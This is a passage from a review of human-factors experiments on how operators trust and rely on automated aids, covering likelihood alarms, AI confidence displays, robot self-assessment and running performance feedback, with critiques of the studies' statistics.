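The group that saw hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two, mainly because they tracked less well. They kept leaving the tracking task to check photographs that were nearly always safe. They could have worked out how likely a photograph was to be safe when the alarm was silent only by combining their two rates with the frequency of threats, which nobody had told them. People shown predictive values could read that probability directly. Neither trust nor compliance differed significantly between the groups.

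Du and colleagues use the predictive values as a standard for behaviour. They reason that if 97% of silences are safe, the operator should check the other 3%. But the operator does not know which 3% those are, and random checks would find almost none of the missed threats. Checking a silence gained at most 0.15 points on average with the more reliable detector and about 0.4 with the other, before subtracting the lost tracking time, so the best policy was probably to check none. The group with predictive values came closest to either standard.

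The same reasoning casts doubt on their view that participants checked too many alarms. With the less reliable detector, 46% of alarms were false and checking could save up to 2.3 points on average, so some of that checking may have been worthwhile.

Every group in the experiment was given a figure, so it shows only that some figures are better than others. Schuler compared people with and without likelihood information and found that the information led people to adjust their behaviour slightly faster. Participants received feedback after each trial, so they could learn how good the detector was without being told. A stated likelihood might matter more to operators who seldom find out whether an alarm was real, but Schuler's study could not test this.

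### An aid whose confidence people barely used

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports the least encouraging results. In three experiments, each with about 36 people in the analysis, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Before each image, an aid gave its answer and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that a higher number meant its answer was more likely to be correct. The second experiment left out the number, and the third restored it and added a running score.

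People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed it. Including the number made no detectable difference to how much the aid helped. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that included the number, and by 0.55 in the one that did not.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how a person and an aid could reach a joint answer. The third column below gives each model's prediction for a person with a d′ of 2 using this aid, which had a d′ of 3. The last column gives the average amount by which the participants fell short of each model's predictions.

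| Model | How the joint answer is reached | Predicted d′ | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal weighting** | Average the two sets of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| **Uniform weighting** | Average them with equal weight | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| **Optimal contingent criterion** | Require less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the opposite, by the right amounts | 3.3 | 0.69 |
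| **No/no** | Answer "no signal" only if both do | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| **Best decides** | Always follow the better judge | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| **Probability matching** | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| **Coin flip** | In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The ideal in the first row is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6. It exceeds the aid's own d′ because the person and the aid make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Participants did worse than the aid alone and outperformed only the coin flip.

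Probability matching came closest to participants' overall performance, but it does not describe their behaviour, because they deferred to the aid much less often than that model requires. In one account that fitted well, people shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Another account, in which people differed widely in how often they deferred, fitted equally well. Bartlett and McCarley consider the criterion-shift account more plausible. In both accounts, people on average use a good aid too little.

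The ideal calculation is difficult, but participants could have come close to it by following the aid except when its number was below about 0.55. In those cases, 15% of the total, they would have relied on their own judgment. By calculation, this rule would have raised the accuracy of someone who was right 84% of the time alone to almost 96%. Bartlett and McCarley mention a rule of this kind and suspect that participants ignored the numbers to save effort. Participants also had to work out which numbers counted as low.

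The experiments establish the large shortfall much more firmly than they establish that numbers have no benefit. Perfect use of the number would have raised d′ by only 0.3, from 3.3 to 3.6, and the 95% interval for the difference between the first two experiments includes an advantage of up to 0.27 for the version with the number.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found that performance was similar in every format they tested for stating confidence, and well below the ideal. The formats were raw values, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios (how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other), and words with or without a spatial display. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format was unlikely to improve performance dramatically.

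Du and colleagues review two studies with different results. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) added rings to simulated sonar returns to show how likely a target was, but people became no better at telling targets from noise. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that showed how likely a soldier was to be friend or foe. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the likelihood with the identification, and when it used a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart. Format can evidently matter in some tasks, perhaps because people overlook the likelihood more easily when it is shown separately.

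The disappointing results extend beyond tasks with coloured dots. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also found no benefit from confidence information in a task that involved managing uninhabited vehicles. Greater transparency did help people use the automation's advice more accurately.

### Alarm levels and reliability in X-ray screening

An experiment from July 2026 suggests that extra alarm levels might even do harm. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were present in 30% of images. The screening software was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Its binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and its likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Each student screened 100 images with each alarm, at a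 single level of reliability.

With the binary alarm, students' d′ rose with the software's reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 and then 2.8. With the likelihood alarm, d′ was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the 2.56 the software alone would have achieved. Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable systems and binary alarms suit more reliable ones.

Only the second half of that advice has statistical support. The binary alarm was significantly better at 90% reliability, but the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The experiment therefore does not show that a likelihood alarm is better for a less reliable system, although students in the 70% group said in interviews that they preferred it.

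The analysis included 18 people, six at each level of reliability. One unusual student would therefore make up a sixth of a group's average, and differences between the groups could partly reflect who happened to be in them. Each student used both alarms, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhou recruited 21 people but explains only one of the exclusions. That student's accuracy was lower than the software's, which Zhou took as a sign that he had misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions. The main finding weakens this reasoning, because the average student using the likelihood alarm at 90% reliability also had a lower sensitivity than the software.

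The result also fits poorly with Bartlett and McCarley's. Their aid had a similar reliability, and showing its confidence did no detectable harm in groups six times as large. In principle, extra levels can't reduce what a careful operator can achieve, because the operator can treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". If the harm is real, it must come from how people react to the extra messages. Zhou suggests confusion and stress, which are possible causes. A larger experiment should confirm the effect before anyone removes levels from an alarm because of it.

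### When extra levels help

An extra alarm level, like any confidence figure, is useful only if it should change what the operator does. In the example with danger in 2% of cases, suppose a response is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. The operator should then respond to both the upper level (92%) and the lower one (13%), just as they would to a binary alarm. If a response is worthwhile only above 20%, the operator should ignore the 554 lower-level alerts, which a binary alarm would have led them to answer. Because 74 of those alerts are real dangers, ignoring them all is an improvement only if the 20% threshold correctly weighs missed dangers against unnecessary responses.

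This explains part of the disagreement between the experiments. Wiczorek and colleagues' binary alarm gave many more alerts that people should have ignored than alerts they should have acted on, and separating the two kinds helped. Bartlett and McCarley's aid was nearly always right, so stating its confidence added little for people who already followed its answers.

Competing tasks probably explain more of the difference in results. People judging dots had no other task and looked at every image anyway. In the chemical plant and the drone task, attending to an alarm took attention away from other work. Du and colleagues argue that their detector mainly helped people manage their attention, since better information improved tracking but left detection unchanged. But graded alerts don't always help people who have a second task. According to Bartlett and McCarley, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences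 of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which studied alerts about conflicts between aircraft, failed to reproduce the advantage of graded alerts.

Most of these experiments made danger far more common than it usually is in service, so a likelihood label that is accurate in the laboratory can be badly wrong in service. Wiczorek and colleagues' red alert was right 88% of the time when 30% of containers were faulty. If only 2% were faulty, the same alert would be right about 26% of the time. A designer who prints a probability on an alarm therefore has to calculate it for the place where people will use the alarm, and recalculate it if the frequency of danger changes.

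## Experiments with machines that report their confidence in the task at hand

A likelihood alarm indicates how probable a danger is at one moment. Before crossing difficult ground, a robot can report an estimate of how well it will do on the whole task. The operator can then decide how much of the driving to leave to it. The closest test of whether such a report improves decisions is an online study of 155 people by Conlon and colleagues, in which a simulated robot compared its predicted performance with a fixed standard before each drive across a grid.

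### A robot that reports before it drives

The grid was about 30 squares long, and the participant's map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the ground it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris affected the robot only in automatic mode, by knocking it onto a random neighbouring square.

Operators began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the task failed, three if they aborted it, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand. Making ten moves by hand was therefore worthwhile only if it removed a risk of failure greater than 20%. Aborting was better than leaving the robot to drive only if the robot's chance of failure exceeded 60%.

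The researchers randomly assigned each participant to robots with either informed or random confidence reports. The software computed the informed reports from simulated drives and picked the random ones from five labels. A typical report read "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Every participant also did a set of tasks with no report. Some robots followed a good plan, while others chose a move at random about half the time. Participants did not know which kind of robot they had.

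According to the paper, the simulated drives always used the good plan. If so, an erratic robot's informed report would have described a better driver than the one the participant had, which probably made the reports less useful.

Tasks with informed reports had fewer failures and more aborted tasks than tasks with none, and the overall difference in outcomes was significant (χ²(2, 904) = 19.8, p < 0.0001). The test compares the whole mix of successes, failures and aborted tasks, so it does not show how many of the avoided failures became successes. Aborting a task left a participant two points better off than failing it, but the robot still did not reach its goal.

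Participants drove more by hand when a report was poor, but they still left some of the driving to the robot. Conlon and colleagues want further work to check for a bias towards automation. The participants' choice may have been sensible, because the report covered the whole route while the map showed the nearby hazards. A participant could therefore save points by letting the robot drive the clear stretches, even when its report was poor.

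### How strong the result is

Conlon and colleagues call the reports' effect on outcomes moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. Cramér's V runs from 0 to 1 and, when two conditions are compared, equals √(χ²/n), where n is the number of observations. But their figures give √(19.8/904), or 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The same formula gives 0.36 for the difference between good and erratic driving, close to the reported 0.35. How well the robot drove thus mattered more than twice as much as whether it gave an informed report.

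The test also assumes that the tasks are independent, although each person did several. Someone who is careless in one task will tend to be careless in the next, so 904 tasks carry less information than 904 separate people. If tasks by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction would reduce χ² to about 8 and raise the p-value to about 0.02. That correction is rather severe here, because many participants experienced both conditions. A proper analysis would probably still find a difference in outcomes, but with less certainty than the printed p-value implies.

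Participants rated their trust in the robot after each set of four tasks. These ratings did not rise significantly with informed reports (one-tailed p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Two-tailed tests would give 0.12 and 0.51.

The trust tests have a similar problem with independence. The number of tasks implies two sets per participant, or about 310 ratings on each scale, but one test has 1,150 degrees of freedom, far more than 310 ratings allow. Each rating seems to have been counted four times, once for each task in the set, which would make the p-values too small. However, the tests were also less sensitive than they could have been, because they did not compare each participant's ratings with and without reports.

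A small rise in trust therefore remains possible. The test statistics imply that informed reports moved trust by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, while good driving raised it by at least a full standard deviation. The same researchers' conference paper *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022) lists increased trust among the results of an online experiment with this kind of report. Both papers report better performance and better choices of when to rely on the robot, so those findings are better supported. According to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, a later experiment with a physical robot, whose successes and failures participants could see, had similar results.

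### Three displays that people liked but that did not raise trust

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, tested displays of confidence in individual answers. Their 74 participants, mostly students in Glasgow, reviewed 160 images labelled by a neural network. The researchers chose images so that half the labels were wrong, and cropped and blurred half the images to make the labels harder to judge. After seeing each label, participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100, then kept the label or replaced it.

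Each participant used four displays, each for 40 images. One gave no confidence information. The other three showed confidence by colouring the label red, yellow or green, by giving a percentage, or by drawing a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

| Display | Average trust | Labels accepted | Seconds per image | People's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No confidence shown** | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
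| **Colour** | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| **Percentage** | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| **Bar graph** | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.18). The number of labels people accepted differed slightly overall, but not significantly between any two displays. Half the participants liked the bar graph best, though it also took the most time.

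Trust was higher after the classifier labeled an image correctly. On clear images, it averaged 72 after a correct label and 24 after a wrong one. On blurred images, the averages were 51 and 36. Participants were told to base their ratings on their whole experience with the classifier, but such large swings suggest that they were mostly rating the label they had just seen.

Because the classifier was wrong half the time, a useful display would have raised trust in correct labels and lowered it in wrong ones, rather than raising trust overall. Ingram and colleagues found no such pattern in either trust or acceptance, which is stronger evidence against the displays than the flat averages are. The displays could have helped little on clear images, where people already accepted 87% of the correct labels and only 7% of the wrong ones. On blurred images, people accepted 60% of the correct labels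 and 31% of the wrong ones, so better information could have helped, but the displays made no detectable difference there either.

Ingram and colleagues suggest that the formats may have been hard to use, that people could do the task without help, or that the classifier's poor reliability outweighed any benefit from the display. They cite more favourable evidence from Verame and colleagues (2016), whose participants were more likely to accept an automatic document reader's decisions when it displayed "very high" confidence than "medium" or "low" confidence.

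### A classifier that asks for help

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, offer another explanation in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. They argue that trust did not rise in the Glasgow experiment because the classifier's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right.

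Researchers compared two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used its ordinary output probability as its confidence. The other took its confidence from a second network that the researchers had trained to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. In each session, a participant saw 50 photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph appeared beside a message stating whether the classifier needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the photograph personally.

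In the first round of the experiment, the classifier requested help whenever its confidence was below a threshold that began at 50%. The threshold fell by five percentage points each time the participant declined a request and rose by five each time the participant intervened without one. A classifier with 43% confidence in a photograph would therefore request help at the start of a session, but not after two declined requests had lowered the threshold to 40%.

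| First round, average per 50 photographs | Ordinary confidence | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that the participant caught, out of 10 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Needless interventions | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Final labels that were correct | 90% | 95% |
| Participant's sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Points earned, out of the maximum | 72% | 87% |

The first row and the last two are calculated from the published averages. The scoring penalised needless interventions and uncorrected errors equally, so a participant who never intervened would have earned 80%. People working with the ordinary classifier scored lower than that, while people working with the classifier with learned confidence scored higher. Trust ratings were also 34% higher for the classifier with learned confidence, and 52% higher in a second round. The paper summarises these two results as an improvement of about 40%.

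This is good evidence that accurate requests for help improve decisions, but it does not settle why the Glasgow displays failed. The HRL participants saw the numerical confidence only after the final label was in, so the number could not guide that decision. They were responding to the requests, which worked like an alarm. The HRL classifiers were also much more accurate than the one in Glasgow. Every HRL participant received some form of confidence information, so the experiment could only compare good information with poor information.

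The moving threshold adapts to what operators do, whether or not they are right, so an operator who ignores justified requests will receive fewer of them. Once refusals outnumber unprompted interventions by ten, the threshold reaches zero and the requests stop. By the rule for relying on a machine, the threshold should depend on the operator's skill, the cost of intervening and the stakes, which the operator's habits don't reliably indicate. The second round replaced the threshold with a network that predicted whether the participant would help. The network has a similar weakness, since the people least likely to help may be the ones who most need a request.

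Each round had only eight participants. All sixteen were engineers and scientists at HRL with experience of AI. The researchers also worked at HRL and have applied for a patent on the system. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to people who know less about AI, or to operators with other work to do. The differences were large and appeared in both rounds, but a test at another institution would be much more convincing.

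### Showing the limits on a vehicle's behaviour

A display can also show the operator how much error is acceptable. In *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, Trujillo tested this at NASA's Langley Research Center with nine people, who watched a simulated drone fly towards a point it had to reach at a set time. The simplest display showed only the drone and its planned path. The next added the drone's predicted error on arrival in latitude, longitude, altitude and time, with acceptable errors on a green background and larger ones on red. Three further versions added the range of possible errors, their numerical values, and the likelihood of each value.

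Each person watched fifteen 30-second flights, three with each display, and at 10, 20 and 30 seconds rated their confidence that the drone would arrive within the limits. Trujillo then derived an equation for the last rating:

final rating = 36 + 0.24 × (rating at 20 s) + 0.21 × (rating at 10 s) + adjustments

The equation adds 15, 9 or 0 points depending on the person's frustration and performance, subtracts 9 points if the drone strayed far from its path, and adds 6 points for the earliest and latest flights. For a person in the top group who gave ratings of 60 and then 70, it predicts a final rating of 80 in the middle of the session, or 71 if the drone strayed far. The equation accounted for about 60% of the variation in the ratings.

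The equation did not include which display people saw. Trujillo suggests that the displays may have had an effect that was counted in the equation as an effect of the drone's errors, because the displays made those errors easier to see. With nine people, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between displays. The participants had no control over the drone, so the study cannot show whether a visible limit helps an operator choose when to intervene. McGuirl and Sarter tested that choice more directly by giving pilots in icing conditions a confidence display that changed during the flight.

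### Confidence in advice from AI systems

Studies of AI systems that give advice have also had mixed results. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough on its own to improve joint decisions. The reliance rule suggests how this can happen. If a system is 60% confident in an answer and the person would also be right 60% of the time on such cases, rejecting the advice gains nothing, however well the person understands the figure.

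Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a system's confidence influenced trust less than its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. This agrees with the results from Glasgow. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI systems, confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the system's explanations. The paper also cites a more encouraging result from Tschandl and colleagues (2020), who found that AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence information. Clinicians may benefit more because they can apply their own knowledge when the system is unsure.

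A machine's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a difference of only about 0.14 points.

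Warmsley and colleagues describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) that shows the machine's confidence only when doing so is likely to help. The system predicts whether a person will rely on the machine with and without a confidence display, and shows the display if it would make the person's reliance more appropriate. This reduced the number of displays while avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance. Like the displays themselves, the system depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's chance of success.

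### When the stated confidence is wrong

Conlon and colleagues found that participants tended to follow confidence reports regardless of their accuracy, but they pooled informed and random reports, so the finding does not show separately how people reacted to the random ones. They also left random reports out when they compared outcomes and trust between reporting conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether a false report is worse than none.

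People can learn to correct for false confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI system had correctly identified the more common colour among moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the system's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The system was right half the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials.

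| Relation of confidence to accuracy | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed (lower confidence when right)** | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident system's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

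Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with an equation for how people convert the stated confidence c into a perceived probability v that the system is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the stated figure. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the figure at face value. On average, b started at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so people initially treated a stated 20% as 41%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the error in v. Most people who failed to master reversed confidence ended with a w close to zero, so they had stopped using the figure but had not learned to invert it.

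Operators of real machines would rarely learn this quickly. The experiment's confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones far more clearly than most real machines' figures can. In the overconfident condition, for example, an answer given with 60% confidence was almost certainly wrong. Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, whereas an operator whose machine fails once in 100 cases would need about 2,500 cases to see as many. If the machine's calibration changed with the weather or a software update, the operator would have to start learning again.

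Exaggerated confidence may sometimes help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes work from 2022 in which people made better final decisions when AI systems were presented as more confident than they should have been. This is plausible where people give good advice too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did. But people who already tend to over-rely would do so even more, and people who discovered the exaggeration could learn to discount the reported confidence. Exaggeration also makes operators misapply explicit thresholds. An operator who should take over below 85% will leave the machine in control if it shows 90% when its real chance of success is 80%.

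Confidence labels can mislead operators even when the calculation behind them is sound. The demonstration in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* used the same five labels as the 2022 experiment but different boundaries between them. A score four-fifths of the way up the scale was labelled "good" in 2022 and "very good" in the later work, so an operator who moved from one robot to the other would need to relearn what the labels meant.

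### Why decisions can improve without higher trust

A confidence display can improve an operator's decisions without changing their trust in the machine. In the example of the machine that showed 0.99 in half its cases and 0.81 in the rest, the figures helped the operator choose when to take over, but the machine's own success rate was still 90%. An operator with well-calibrated trust should therefore rate the machine's general reliability the same with or without the display.

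Conlon and colleagues' questionnaire asked about the robot's performance after each set of four tasks, so the effects of favourable and unfavourable reports could cancel out in the answers. Asking after each report how likely the robot was to complete that task would have been more sensitive. If the answers rose and fell with the robot's actual chances, trust would be better calibrated even if its average stayed the same.

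Trust may also rise for a poor reason. An operator who takes over whenever that machine shows 0.81 will see it act alone only in cases where it succeeds 99% of the time, and may come to overestimate how often it succeeds overall. Something related may have happened at HRL, although participants there saw the classifier's label for every photograph. They rated the classifier with learned confidence as the better performer, even though both were equally accurate. They may have been reasonably crediting it for requesting help at the right times. But if they thought its labels were more accurate, they were wrong and could over-rely on it when it did not request help. Asking participants separately about the labels and the requests for help would distinguish these explanations. Conlon and colleagues similarly propose separate scales for trust in a robot's reasoning and trust in its driving.

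## Experiments with running feedback on the machine's performance

Performance feedback is a record of what the machine has already done, unlike a confidence report, which is a forecast. A manual or an instructor can give operators a reliability figure, such as 90%, before they use the machine. During use, a display can keep a running score, or show a cue only when the operator's trust has drifted away from the machine's performance. An advance figure requires earlier tests of the machine. A running score requires a way to check whether the machine was right in each case, and a cue also requires an estimate of the operator's trust.

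### A reliability figure given in advance

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, tested what happens when people are given the wrong reliability figure in advance. In two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four, participants did two tasks at once with automation that was 75% reliable. Beforehand, one group was told it was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%.

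People initially believed the reliability figure they had heard. After the first day, those who had started too high gave estimates that no longer differed from the true reliability, but those who had started too low went on underestimating the automation throughout both experiments. This may be because failures attract more attention than successes, so someone who expects 90% reliability notices the extra failures sooner than someone who expects 60% notices the missing ones. A designer who understates reliability to be safe may therefore leave operators with a lasting false impression. The practical harm was small here because the groups used the automation to a similar extent.

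Experience can also mislead operators when failures are rare. If a machine fails once in 100 cases, 61% of operators will have seen no failure after 50 cases, and they can't tell from experience alone that it isn't perfect. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) compares learning reliability from a description with learning it from use, for warnings about phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal information.

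### Seeing errors one at a time

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three more studies in which students searched slides for a camouflaged soldier. The students considered their automated aid trustworthy at first, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

Giving students a total at the end seems to have the opposite effect to running feedback. In the group's 2002 work, students who were told after 200 slides how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than students who were not. Running feedback and totals were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. But the same record could plausibly look worse when students see it one error at a time. Suppose a student is wrong on 40 of 200 slides and the aid on 20, and their errors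 are independent. The aid will be wrong on about 16 slides that the student got right, and right on about 36 that the student got wrong. A student who remembers the 16 but loses count of the 36 will think the aid is less accurate.

A display that scored both the aid and the student would show 90% for the aid and 80% for the student, while one that scored only the aid would leave the student to guess their own score. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) compared feedback on the machine with feedback on the operator as ways of helping people notice changes in reliability. Each group had only ten people, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

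Dzindolet and colleagues also found that students who knew why the aid might err distrusted it less and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". The explanation apparently led students to excuse the errors without helping them to recognise them. A more useful explanation would help operators predict when the aid is likely to err. For example, an operator who learns that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can check the slides with shadows and accept the rest. Experimenters can test whether an explanation is useful by measuring agreement separately for right and wrong advice. A useful explanation should lower agreement with wrong advice, while one that merely excuses errors will raise agreement with both.

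### How trust moves after a success or a failure

In the experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an aid, answered again and rated their trust.

Failures changed trust more than successes did. Trust fell further after a failure if the person's final answer was wrong, and rose further after a success if their first answer had been wrong. Two operators who see identical records from the same machine can therefore end up trusting it to different degrees, depending on how often its errors hurt them, even though a running score counts every error equally.

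An accurate running record of a machine that usually succeeds falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, so operators who give failures more weight are not necessarily biased. If a machine has succeeded in 90 of 100 cases, one more success raises its record from 90.0% to 90.1%, while one more failure lowers it to 89.1%, a change nine times as large. A failure also lowers a simple average more when it comes early. After four successes, a failure takes the record from 100% to 80%, but after 99 successes it takes it only to 99%. Operators go wrong if their trust stays low after the record has recovered, or falls much further than the record does.

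People's trust in a machine does not always rise as the machine improves. In two experiments, people made 300 judgements about which colour was dominant in an image, with help from an aid whose accuracy changed during the task. Trust started high and declined when accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, but it also declined when accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. It rose only when accuracy rose from 70% to 100%. A poor start may have persuaded people to stop paying attention to the aid. Showing them its overall accuracy would not have corrected them quickly, because an aid that improves steadily from 50% to 100% has averaged only 75% by the time it reaches 100%.

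Later errors affect trust as well as early ones. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006) found that the more recent the errors were, the lower people rated the aid's reliability and their trust in it. Older adults in the study adjusted their behaviour to the aid, but took longer.

Running feedback should help most when reliability changes, because a figure given in advance goes out of date. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines how running feedback affects trust and self-confidence when automation's reliability varies during use. Measuring both is sensible because, in the colour experiments, the aid's reliability influenced trust more as people grew more confident in themselves.

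A designer who wants feedback to track changes in a machine's performance has to decide how many past cases the score should cover. Suppose the machine's success rate drops suddenly from 95% to 75%. Twenty cases later, a score covering the last 100 cases will still be about 91%. A score covering only the last 20 will average about 75%, but it will vary more by chance. Even if the success rate had stayed at 95%, the 20-case score would be 85% or lower about one time in 13, giving the operator false alarms about the machine's reliability.

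### Recent performance against expectations

People may judge a machine by whether it is doing better or worse than usual. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a model of trust on this idea and fitted it to data from 51 volunteers. Each volunteer supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching a 50-by-50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. A slider set how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation covered the ground faster but was less likely to confirm that it had found someone. Volunteers could also earn points by answering subtraction problems.

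A 14-question scale gave each person's starting level of trust. During the search, people reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each change moved the recorded level by five percentage points. The simulation paused if someone went 45 seconds without reporting.

The model subtracts the swarm's long-run rate of finding survivors from its recent rate. If the swarm has found 15 survivors in five minutes, an average of three a minute, but only two in the last minute, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, which counts as a disappointment. If it had found only five survivors in five minutes, the same two in the last minute would give a difference of 2 − 1 = +1, which would count as a pleasant surprise.

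The printed formula divides the long-run term by an extra factor of two, without explanation. If both rates are measured in the same units of time, it gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 in the first case, which turns the disappointment into a surprise. This matters because the model uses different equations for positive and negative differences. The factor could be a misprint or reflect a choice of units.

Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how their trust persisted after good and bad spells. They called 59% ambivalent, 33% pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8% optimistic (the opposite pattern). These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the analysis seems to have left out two volunteers. The ambivalent group's fitted response to a shortfall was still 2.7 times as strong as its response to an equal surplus. The pessimistic group's fitted numbers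 are harder to accept because they imply that, within a bad spell, a larger shortfall slightly raises trust.

The researchers tested the models on a second session with the same people. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a shared model had a smaller worst-case error than models fitted to individuals. They suggest that the individual models followed quirks of the first session too closely. That may be right, but the largest error among four or sixteen people will also tend to be smaller than the largest among all of them. Every model included the comparison with long-run performance, so the study does not show that this comparison predicts trust better than recent performance alone would.

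A search can slow down simply because most of the survivors are already safe. If the operator takes the slower rate as a sign that the swarm is failing, or a displayed score based on recent results drops because of it, trust will fall even though the swarm is working as well as before.

### Cues that appear only when trust is wrong

A continuous score takes up attention even when the operator's trust is sound. Okamura and Yamada (2020) proposed showing a cue only when trust needs correcting. According to Taylor's summary, their method is meant to identify operators who wrongly rank the machine above themselves (over-trust) or below themselves (under-trust).

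In one experiment, 116 people used a drone simulator to inspect roads for potholes, either by hand or with automatic inspection that became less reliable in bad weather. The software inferred over-trust or under-trust from whether people chose manual or automatic inspection. Taylor reports that all four kinds of cue tested improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The clearest benefit was in correcting over-trust. Later systems try to act before a person makes a mistake. For example, Fukuchi and Yamada's system predicts whether a confidence display will improve a person's choice.

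A simpler trigger is the size of the gap between the operator's trust and the machine's performance. The invented cases below compare the two, with a cue for any gap above 0.08.

| Operator's trust | Operator's own success rate | Machine's success rate | Cue for wrong ranking | Cue for large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Yes | No |
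| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the operator overrates the machine but is right to rely on it, so the gap cue interrupts unnecessarily. In the third, the ranking is wrong, but relying on the machine is only two percentage points worse, which might matter less than the effort of taking over. The best trigger would combine the two approaches and depend on how much the operator stands to lose by their present choice.

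Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a testbed that responds to gaps between a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness. Fifteen people worked with the chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The software scored both trust and trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and reacted when the scores differed by more than 0.06 in the legal tasks, 0.07 in the financial tasks or 0.08 in the hiring tasks. It could show a warning, and a hidden observer could also have the chatbot correct or explain its answer.

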